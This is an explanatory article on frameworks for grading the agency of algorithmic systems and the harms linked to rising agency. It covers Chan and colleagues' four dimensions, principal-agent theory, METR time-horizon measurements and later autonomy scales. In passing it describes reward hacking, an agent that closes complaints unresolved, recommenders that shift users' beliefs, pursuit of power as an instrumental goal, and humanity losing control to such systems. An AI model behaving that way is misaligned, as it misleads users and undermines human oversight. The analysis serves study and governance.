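# Degrees of agency in algorithmic systems and the harms linked to them

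## What does it mean for an algorithm to have more or less agency?

An algorithmic system is software that turns inputs into predictions, decisions or actions, such as a search engine, a program that sets rents, a chatbot, or a controller for a building's cooling. Some systems follow steps that a person has spelled out. Others are given a goal and work out the steps themselves, and some of these act on the result before anyone has looked at it. A system's agency is the degree to which it pursues goals by means that nobody prescribed and affects the world without a person in between. A pocket calculator has almost no agency, while a program told to run an online shop for a month and make a profit has a good deal.

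Interest in algorithmic agency comes from the claim that systems do more damage, or a different kind of damage, as they gain agency. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) made that claim to researchers who study the fairness and accountability of algorithms already in use. The paper named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but did not define what an agent is.

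### The four dimensions

*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal set by its operators or designers without concrete instructions for how to do it. A kitchen machine that can act on the request "dinner for six" would score higher than one that follows a recipe line by line.

*Directness of impact* is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. A program that advises a bank clerk to refuse a loan has less of it than a program that refuses the loan itself.

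*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. The definition concerns behaviour, so an observer can judge a system to be goal-directed without finding the objective in its code or assuming that the system wants anything.

*Long-term planning* is the degree to which designers have built or trained a system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over long periods. A chess program that gives up a piece now for a better position ten moves later plans in this sense.

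Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" in another sense. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to a training procedure that could return many different models, all equally accurate on test data of the kind they trained on. Those models can behave very differently in use, even when their training differed only in the random number that started it. Chan and colleagues cite this work for their own definition, but they use the word for instructions that leave open how a finished system does its job, rather than for training data that leave open which model comes out. From here on, the word has only their meaning.

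### Two ways to compile a literature review

Chan and colleagues illustrate increasing agency with the example of a researcher who needs a literature review. With a search engine, she types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would produce the review given only the topic.

| Dimension | Search engine | System that takes only the topic |
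|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The researcher writes each query and picks each paper | The system chooses the queries, the papers and the outline |
| Directness of impact | Nothing enters the review unless she puts it there | Text enters the review without her approval at each step |
| Goal-directedness | The engine ranks results for one query at a time | Every step serves the finished review |
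| Long-term planning | She decides what to look for next | What the system reads early on shapes what it looks for later |

Chan and colleagues add that the user of the second system would not need to say which papers are relevant, and would not be able to. She saves labour by giving up control over that choice.

In 2023, a system that could do this was still partly hypothetical. WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, did it only "to some extent". Such systems are now ordinary products. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a service that takes one prompt, works for 5 to 30 minutes, and returns a cited report drawn from hundreds of online sources. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025) presents a more specialised tool, SurveyMaster. Given a description of one topic in materials science, it retrieved and analysed about 1,000 papers and produced a survey of more than 70 pages.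 Both accounts come from the developers, so they are better evidence of how little the user has to specify than of how good the reviews are.

These products score lowest on directness of impact because their reports go to a person, who can check them before anything else happens. Since a February 2026 update, users of OpenAI's service can also follow its progress, interrupt it and restrict its searches to sites they trust. A user who does all this gets a less agentic system than one who types a topic and forwards the result unread, even though the model is the same. Agency therefore depends on how a system is deployed as well as on its software.

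### Why agency comes in degrees

A yes-or-no definition of agency would first have to settle a long-standing disagreement about what the word means. Psychologists tie agency to intentions, plans and self-control, while sociologists tend to contrast it with the social structures that constrain people. Computer scientists have not agreed on a meaning either. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find that "agent" still has no standard definition and that even leading companies differ in what they emphasize. OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Lassiter and Bent also treat agency as a matter of degree, but they divide it into five dimensions of their own.

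Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids the dispute over whether a system counts as an agent. It also fits the systems better, since many fall between a search engine and a program that writes a review when given only a topic. However, some systems are hard to rank this way. Suppose each system had a score for underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and long-term planning. System A clearly has more agency than system B if it scores at least as high on all four and higher on at least one. But a trading program that buys and sells within milliseconds, with no person involved, would score higher on directness than a planning tool that drafts a twenty-year transport strategy for a committee to discuss, and lower on long-term planning. Chan and colleagues' definitions contain no units or weights, so they don't determine which of the two is more agentic.

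The claim that "more agentic systems do more harm" is therefore clear enough to test only when all four dimensions rise together, or when one rises and the others stay the same. In other cases, its meaning depends on how the dimensions are weighted, and nobody has supplied those weights.

### The principal and the agent

In economics, *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent some authority to make decisions. Its main example is the relationship between a company's shareholders and its managers. If both sides pursue their own advantage, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests.

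The principal can respond with audits, budget limits and well-designed pay. The agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct. Some gap between what the agent decides and what would have served the principal best usually remains, and Jensen and Meckling call its money value the residual loss. Hence their formula:

agency costs = the principal's monitoring costs + the agent's bonding costs + the residual loss

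Nobody can in general bring this sum down to zero, because checking everything the agent does costs money too.

Much of the trouble comes from unequal information. Kolt (2025) uses hiring as an example in *Governing AI Agents*, a legal article that applies the theory to AI. A job candidate knows more about her weaknesses than the employer does, and once she is hired, the employer may still struggle to judge her work. Someone who sets an AI agent to work is in a similar position, particularly in a setting where nobody has tried that agent before. Outsiders cannot always check the agent's work afterwards either. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

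Chan and colleagues connect their dimensions of agency to the principal-agent relation, with people as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent. Directness of impact corresponds to the fact that the agent acts in the principal's place. Long-term planning matters because the principal's goals may be far in the future, and underspecification arises because the principal does not tell the agent how to do the task. Chan and colleagues don't explicitly link goal-directedness to any part of the relation, but it fits most naturally with the agent's incentives, since the agent may pursue something slightly different from what the principal wants.

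The comparison is weakest at that point. A manager has her own interests and responds to a bonus, whereas an AI system has whatever objective its designers and training gave it, and Kolt doubts that financial rewards or penalties would change how it goes about a task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a conflict of interest remains even when the principal can write the agent's objective. Nobody can write the objective out completely, so an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes customers' complaints without resolving them. The agent may also act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a vendor's web page. The same work describes the agent's permissions as a dial. Wider permissions save the principal from reviewing each step, but they raise the residual loss because more actions can go wrong.

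### Learning from reward

Much of the evidence on agency concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. The software observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The situation changes, partly because of its action, and the cycle repeats. The software tries many actions, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from pictures that people have labeled, it is never shown the correct action. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

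What counts is reward over the whole run. In the usual formulation the software learns to maximise the sum

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and *γ* (gamma) a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. With *γ* at 0 only the next reward matters. With *γ* at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps further on still keeps more than a third of its weight. A cleaning robot may earn nothing for driving back to its charger and yet learn to do so, since a flat battery would put an end to all later reward.

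Three of the four dimensions are thus part of the method. The reward is a quantifiable objective, the designer leaves the means open, and a high *γ* makes distant consequences count. The fourth, directness of impact, is a separate choice. A program that learns to play Go this way only places stones on a board, while Google and its laboratory DeepMind, according to Chan and colleagues, use systems that control real cooling equipment.

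Algorithms can also gain agency without reinforcement learning. Language models, which first learn to predict the next word of a text, can carry out multi-step tasks once someone connects them to other software. Developers also combine the two approaches. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its research service on difficult browsing tasks, and reports that this taught the service to plan a sequence of steps and to backtrack.

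### Autonomy, capability and moral agency

Autonomy means operation without human direction or oversight. Chan and colleagues place it closest to directness of impact and use the example of a factory robot to separate it from agency. Many such robots run for long periods with no operator, but they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are there to make. On this account, they are autonomous but have no agency. "Very little agency" would be more consistent with a framework built on degrees, because a welding robot does change the world without a person in between. It scores high on directness and close to zero on underspecification, since engineers have usually fixed its every movement. The example still shows that removing the operator does not by itself produce a system that finds its own means to an end.

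Capability is what a system can do when it is given a task and tries to complete it. Kolt contrasts a chatbot that can explain how to run an online phishing campaign with an agent that can carry one out. Both may draw on the same knowledge of phishing, but the agent also has affordances, which are opportunities to act that a deployment provides, such as an email account or web access. Whether the agent would send the messages depends on its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has several options.

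Capability and agency are hard to separate in practice. Chan and colleagues define underspecification by what a system can accomplish without detailed instructions, which is partly a measure of capability. They also expect agency to emerge from general improvements that weren't intended to produce it. Their example is that language models reason through a sequence of steps far better when the prompt includes the words "let's think step-by-step", and this skill also helps with long tasks. If the most capable systems are usually also the most agentic, we can't tell from a record of their failures which property caused them.

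A system can score high on all four dimensions without being conscious (able to have experiences) or a moral agent (able to deserve praise or blame). Chan and colleagues set both ideas aside, and Kolt also excludes moral agency. Chan and colleagues insist that people remain responsible whatever the system's score, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

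### Harm, systemic harm and delayed harm

A harm is a setback to somebody's interests, such as health, money or rights. Kolt cites the risk that an AI agent with access to banking tools fails to follow its instructions and loses its user's money. In that case, the damage is immediate and the agent's action harms the user directly.

A *systemic harm* spreads through a society or a market, often as the sum of many small actions. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A rent increase too small to attract much notice in one flat affects the whole market when it is repeated across a great many.

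A *delayed harm* appears well after the action that caused it. For example, a recommender system, which picks the posts or videos people see, may learn by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over long periods. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users like or believe if that will keep them engaged later, though each recommendation may look harmless at the time. Chan and colleagues think harms that are both systemic and delayed may be more insidious than immediate ones, because even systems that make only low-stakes decisions can produce them.

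## Which harms did the first framework expect from rising agency?

Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate the harms of algorithms instead of documenting them afterwards. They argued that developers will build systems with more agency, that companies and governments will deploy them even when they work badly, and that the added agency will cause new harms or worsen existing ones. They supported some of these claims much better than others.

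### Why agency would rise

The most obvious reason to build more agentic systems is money. A company with a more agentic system needs fewer people to make decisions or write out procedures. It may also get better results, because a system that chooses its own method can find solutions no person would have tried. Chan and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked confusing at the time.

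Armed forces have a similar reason to want to make decisions faster than their opponents. If one military introduces a more agentic system, its rivals may rush to match it and neglect safety, as states did in earlier weapons races. The prestige of building advanced AI adds to the pressure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has described the creation of beings far more intelligent than humans as "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time".

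Chan and colleagues also saw few regulatory barriers to more agentic systems. The European Union's draft AI Act classified systems by their use and data, and the United Kingdom left AI regulation to the regulators of each sector. Neither approach covered the development of agentic systems as such. This part of the argument has become dated. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. But outside evaluators still need a company's permission to examine its work.

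The remaining technical reason is that agency may emerge unplanned as systems improve in general. Language models are trained to predict text, but some turned out to be able to do arithmetic or learn a new task from a few examples, often only above a certain size. They can also imitate the people who wrote their training text, which may include pursuing goals as people do. A developer could therefore increase a system's agency by accident, and a rule that covered only deliberate attempts to build agents would miss such cases.

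Chan and colleagues consider the objection that many deployed AI systems don't work, which should discourage buyers from trusting them with more. They reply that hype and investment outweigh this deterrent, and note that companies have repeatedly deployed systems that then failed. This reply makes deployment plausible, but it also means that some of the expected damage would come from systems not working rather than from their agency.

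### Harm that is spread out and arrives late

The first harm on the list is both systemic and delayed, which makes it hard to trace to its cause and hard to undo.

Chan and colleagues expect recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over long periods to influence users more, because these systems have an incentive to change what users want or believe. Systems that only predict the next click have less of this incentive. Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all deployed long-term recommenders by the time of the paper, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had a practical way to measure the effect on real platforms.

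Their other evidence has less to do with agency. They cite suspicions that social media harms mental health and deepens political division, but note that studies have found mixed results. They also say that many of these harms don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. The rent-setting program they mention shows that an algorithm may do systemic harm, but they don't claim that it planned ahead. Since systems with little agency can do systemic and delayed harm, the argument can establish at most that agency makes such harm more likely or more severe.

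### Collective disempowerment

Communities govern themselves by deciding together how to run their affairs. Chan and colleagues expect agentic systems to weaken this ability because such systems will seem able to handle important public functions with little human help. They describe two ways this could happen.

In one case, all humans lose power to algorithmic systems. A society might hand over a function deliberately, for example by letting a system set tax policy, or gradually, as separate organisations each delegate a little more to save money. Each organisation may care too little about the risk to society to stop, even if the combined effect is large.

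Taking the power back could then be difficult. Designers struggle to write an objective that captures what they want, and a system trained on a correct objective may still behave differently in a new setting. People would also struggle to understand the system's reasons, since they could learn little about a plan spanning hundreds of decisions from an explanation of one. Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that the use of political power is legitimate only if people can know why those in power decide as they do. On that view, a system that set good tax rates for reasons nobody could follow would still do harm.

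Power could also concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", a group that includes software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. One reason Chan and colleagues give is that large companies already produce most large-scale machine-learning results, and scale is one of the main ways to increase agency. The other is that more agentic systems could take over work that algorithms can't yet do, such as running a business, which would extend the influence of whoever controls them.

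The point about scale is about the cost of training the best systems. If only a few companies can afford it, they gain power whether those systems are agents or image generators. Agency matters more to the second reason, because a system that needs constant supervision can't take over running a business.

Both outcomes could occur, at different times or in different parts of a society. Chan and colleagues stress that the transfer of decisions to algorithms is not inevitable, since it would result from collective human choices, but they don't say the same about the coding elite.

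### Harms not yet identified

The last category is unidentified harms that may arise from behaviour nobody designed. Chan and colleagues discuss two possible sources. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. The other is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as money or influence, which help with almost any further goal. For the second, they had only early evidence from language models' statements about themselves, and they warn that expressing a wish for power differs from seeking it.

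### Which dimension leads to which harm?

Chan and colleagues define four dimensions of agency but rarely say which one produces a given harm. The table shows how directly they connect each dimension to each harm. "Argued" means they give a reason why the dimension would lead to the harm, even if they don't name the dimension. "Implied" means the connection depends on a passing remark or a point made elsewhere in the paper. "Empty" means they offer no connection.

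| Harm | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic and delayed harm | Empty | Implied: automated decisions already do similar harm | Implied: the recommender pursues a metric | Argued: changing users now pays off later |
| Power passes from all humans | Implied: designers no longer set out the procedure | Argued: people hand over decisions | Implied: a correct objective is hard to write | Argued: long plans are hard to understand |
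| Power concentrates in the builders | Implied: systems take on work without detailed instructions | Implied: systems take on work without supervision | Empty | Empty |
| Reward hacking | Implied: the system finds an unforeseen route | Empty | Argued: the paper names this dimension | Empty |
| Instrumental goals | Implied: nobody asks for the extra goal | Implied: through reinforcement learning | Implied: through reinforcement learning | Implied: through reinforcement learning |

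Only four of the twenty cells contain an argument, and none of those four is about underspecification, the absence of detailed instructions. That is surprising, because Chan and colleagues use underspecification to distinguish their subject from earlier work on automated decisions.

The framework mostly ties harm to "increasingly agentic systems" as a whole. In the row on instrumental goals, for example, the evidence is that further training by reinforcement learning made a language model express such goals more often. The argument is that this kind of training plausibly increases agency, so agency may be associated with the goals. But reinforcement learning can change several dimensions of agency at once, as well as a model's capability, so the result can't show which change was responsible.

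This doesn't make the framework wrong. Chan and colleagues say that the four characteristics increase agency "particularly in combination", and some harms may occur only when more than one is present. For example, a long plan does little damage while a person reviews every step. But someone trying to reduce a harm needs to know whether to shorten the plan or add a reviewer, and the paper seldom provides a basis for choosing.

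### Measuring agency and setting a limit

Chan and colleagues propose quantitative and qualitative metrics of agency, partly to address this gap. Researchers could use these metrics to study when agency causes harm rather than merely accompanying it. Chan and colleagues mention existing tests of long-term planning and goal-directedness, and suggest measuring how well a system accomplishes tasks in the real world.

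They also want evidence before deployment, because auditors usually examine systems already in use, which is too late to anticipate harm. Developers could run small experiments or simulations, and publish "reward reports" that document what a system appears to optimise. Harm in a simulation would be a reason to investigate further, but its absence would not prove the system safe.

Chan and colleagues' most far-reaching proposal is that a society could set a threshold of agency and bar any system above it from sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Limits on computing power could slow the rise of agency in the meantime, although tracking who uses how much would create serious privacy risks. They also discuss a regulator that would have to approve each algorithm before its release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

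A threshold would require a single scale, so a regulator would first have to supply the weights that the framework lacks. The level would also have to apply to each deployment, not only to the model. Even then, a sector ban might miss the harms that the paper's best examples illustrate. Housing and social media are not among the sectors the paper names, and the systems used there may make only low-stakes decisions.

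### Did agency rise as expected?

In their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues expected that larger models, more data and more computing power would probably produce "appreciably more agentic" systems, even without a significant technical breakthrough. They based this on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. They did not claim that systems with significantly more agency than those already in development would arrive soon. They gave neither a date nor an amount, so a fairly small increase would have proved them right.

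METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since produced something close to the task performance metric they wanted. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve relating this length to a model's chance of success. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

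In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a 91-fold increase. The uncertainty is large, with intervals of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the lower bound for Opus 4.5 is still about 25 times the upper bound for GPT-4.

Later models could complete longer tasks, though how much longer is uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She says the test has too few long tasks to separate the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes values above 16 hours as unreliable. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the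 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

The 91-fold figure also overstates how much harder the tasks became. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Much of the first ninefold increase, from 3.5 minutes to half an hour, therefore required little improvement in AI ability. The next elevenfold increase, to 320 minutes, reflects a greater improvement. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

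These measurements relate to two of the four dimensions. A model that completes a long task has found its own method (underspecification) and has usually kept many dependent steps in order (part of long-term planning). Time horizons don't measure how strongly a system pursues an objective or whether it affects the world without a person intervening. METR cautions that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

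OpenAI's account of its own staff gives some evidence on human mediation. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the work agents do there each day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. Nobody can follow sixteen agents step by step, so directness of impact has probably risen too. But the number of agents doesn't show how much of their output the researchers check before using it.

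Agents perform worse on ordinary work than METR's tests suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, whereas a 12-hour horizon would imply success on more than half of METR's tasks of that length. The rate was up from 13% in March, but OpenAI warns that better models may not explain the whole rise, because its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

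Judgment has also lagged behind. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations for one task, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

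Systems have thus become noticeably more agentic, at least in finding methods and carrying out long tasks. Whether this happened without a breakthrough depends on what counts as one. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Chan and colleagues already considered reinforcement learning part of the existing approach and cited scaling laws for it, so their forecast holds by their own standard. A reader could reasonably disagree if they consider the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models a breakthrough.

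AI systems may also have begun to speed up their own development, a cause of rising agency that the 2023 paper did not list. According to Mother Jones, METR concluded in a November 2026 report that progress at Anthropic, measured by well-specified tests, had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't yet check the estimate.

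## Do later frameworks measure the same thing?

Researchers have proposed many other ways to grade agency since 2023. A few keep Chan and colleagues' dimensions. For example, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public catalogue of AI agents, uses them to describe what makes a system agentic. Most others borrow from older scales that engineers made for automated machines, and those scales did not all grade the same thing.

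### From driving levels to agent levels

The most familiar of these scales is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 a single automated system assists. A level 2 car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car can handle all the driving under certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over. At level 4, under specific conditions, the car needs no intervention, and at level 5 it needs no intervention under any conditions.

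These levels describe how a driver and a car divide the work, not how dangerous the car is. A level 2 car whose driver has stopped paying attention may well be more dangerous than a level 4 car on a route it can handle.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving scale to AI agents almost level by level. Its autonomy scale runs from A.0, for a system that can act only as its principal dictates, to A.5, for one that performs every task without oversight or control. An A.3 system does most of the work but relies on the principal for critical decisions.

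Zeigler's 1990 scale for the control of intelligent machines has three levels, none of which includes a supervisor. A machine at the lowest level achieves objectives that someone has set. One at the middle level also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at the top level develops its own objectives. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) prefer this scale to a six-level one for vehicles because it allows for a system that sets its own objectives.

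So the older scales graded either how closely people supervise a machine or what the machine can do by itself. In a white paper from OpenAI in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, combined the two under the name "agenticness", which has four components:

- *Goal complexity* is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
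- *Environmental complexity* is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed. A program that plays every board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess.
- *Adaptability* is how well the system copes with unexpected circumstances.
- *Independent execution* is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human supervision. The example is a car at driving level 3.

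### The model's control and the user's role

Two frameworks from 2025 use a single scale instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade a system by how much control its AI model has over which steps the software carries out and in what order. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade it by the role left to the user. Both scales have five levels, but a level on one does not correspond to the same level on the other.

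| Level | What the model controls (Mitchell and colleagues) | What the user does (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only its own output | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Consultant: gives advice and asks for changes |
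| 4 | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Approver: resolves obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | The code itself, which the model writes and runs | Observer: reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent offers search queries, summaries and code completions. At level 3, the agent plans and carries out the work but asks which literature to explore more deeply. The user can pause it but can't take over. At level 5, the agent produces a finished report with figures from the request, and the user can only watch or shut it down. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.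 Among products available in June 2025, Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, at level 5.

The two scales can place the same agent at opposite ends. An agent that writes and runs a new program whenever its user tells it to, and does nothing in between, belongs at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table and at the bottom of Feng and colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues say elsewhere that a fully autonomous agent runs its code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude this one, but they omit that condition from their table. Feng and colleagues' example of high autonomy is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Mitchell and colleagues' criteria would put it no higher than the middle, because the model chooses only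 what to calculate.

Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as a possible user. An agent that asks a second agent for approval before every action therefore has low autonomy on their scale, even if no human looks at what either agent does. The same arrangement has high directness of impact under Chan and colleagues' definition.

### How Mitchell and colleagues linked autonomy to risk

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face conclude that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what benefits and harms they bring, from sources that included research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped the recurring benefits into 14 values and reasoned about how increasing autonomy would affect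 each one. Their conclusion rests on this survey of claims and on their own arguments, since they did not run agents at different levels of autonomy or count incidents.

| Effect of more autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk grows | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Risk exists at every level because of the base model, and grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
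| Risk and benefit can both grow | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Risk exists at every level because of the base model, and more autonomy can help or hurt | Equity, sustainability |

The base model, which is the language model or other learned model inside the agent, can produce a falsehood at any level. At the lowest level a person can check the output and correct it, whereas a multi-step agent may build a chain of conclusions on the mistake. Security changes most at the top level, where an agent writes its own code and could open breaches its developers did not foresee. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can access and can stop it from communicating with third parties. Agents can raise or lower efficiency, because an accurate one saves time and an inaccurate one leaves its user tracing errors through many steps.

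Some of these arguments are nearly true by definition. Mitchell and colleagues say that the more control people cede, the more potential there is for privacy breaches outside human control, but such breaches can happen only where people have ceded control. It would be more informative to know whether total breaches rise, which also depends on how many breaches people would have caused if they had kept control.

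Other judgments have little support. Mitchell and colleagues know of no rigorous work on the consistency of agents and rely on studies of language models. They mark humanlikeness as a growing risk, but explain only that it is present at all levels. Their appendix lists equity as a growing risk and humanlikeness as both a benefit and a risk, the reverse of their main text. They also find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, although the same appendix lists several, including the complete automation of complex processes. Presumably they mean that the risks outweigh these benefits, but they give no way to compare the two.

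Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good argument for keeping a person between a warning and a missile launch. But the computers only raised an alarm, so it can't show whether risk rises steadily from one level of autonomy to the next.

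Later citations make the claim more strongly. Adewumi and colleagues present it as an observation from Mitchell and colleagues' analysis, although that analysis classified published statements. Adewumi and colleagues' own argument also fits poorly with a steady rise in risk. They oppose full autonomy, which on their scale means a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. But they also think an autonomous weapon one level lower, which only adapts to its surroundings, could threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversees it. In that case, the danger comes mostly from the weapon and the lack of oversight rather than the system's level of autonomy.

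Feng and colleagues are more cautious and don't claim that every higher level is more dangerous. They argue that errors can compound when nobody intervenes, that agents which store passwords raise security concerns, and that a disengaged user may approve risky actions without thinking. But they consider the risks similar whether an agent can earn money entirely by itself or needs a simple approval from its user first. They also suggest that users could make the results worse when the material is too complex for them to understand.

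Shavit and colleagues call agenticness an "impact multiplier". They expect both the benefits and the harms of AI to become more frequent and more pronounced, and to arrive sooner, as agenticness increases. They decline to say which are greater.

### What an agent can affect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link the level of risk mainly to *efficacy*, an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. They grade efficacy by combining how much the agent can change with how consequential the environment is for human life. Environments can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human help, and the results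 may be irreversible.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A robot with a few limited movements therefore gets the same grade (E.3) as a program with almost complete control of a simulation. A system with full control of critical infrastructure would get E.5.

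This divides Chan and colleagues' directness of impact between two scales. Autonomy concerns who directs the agent, while efficacy includes whether the agent affects the world directly or through a person. The division helps describe a program that chooses every move in a board game by itself but affects nothing outside the game.

However, the matrix has no obvious place for software that acts on the world through other software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The second does not operate in a simulation, act through people or handle tangible objects, but it can do harm.

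Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a heuristic and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. They also mention empowerment, a possible measure of how strongly an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would treat positive values below 0.33 as constrained impact and values of 0.67 or more as comprehensive. But they graded real systems using their own judgment rather than this measure.

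### Four systems without a single ranking

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add two more scales. *Goal complexity* rises from a single goal that an agent pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order. *Generality* rises from one specific task to the full range of human cognitive work. With all four scales they build an "agentic profile" for each system:

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
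|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, but people start and end its games and handle technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5, used as a plain chatbot, needs a person to begin each task and verify the output. With tools, Claude can take long sequences of actions and operate other software. A Waymo car drives itself through real traffic, though it may request human help in unusual situations.

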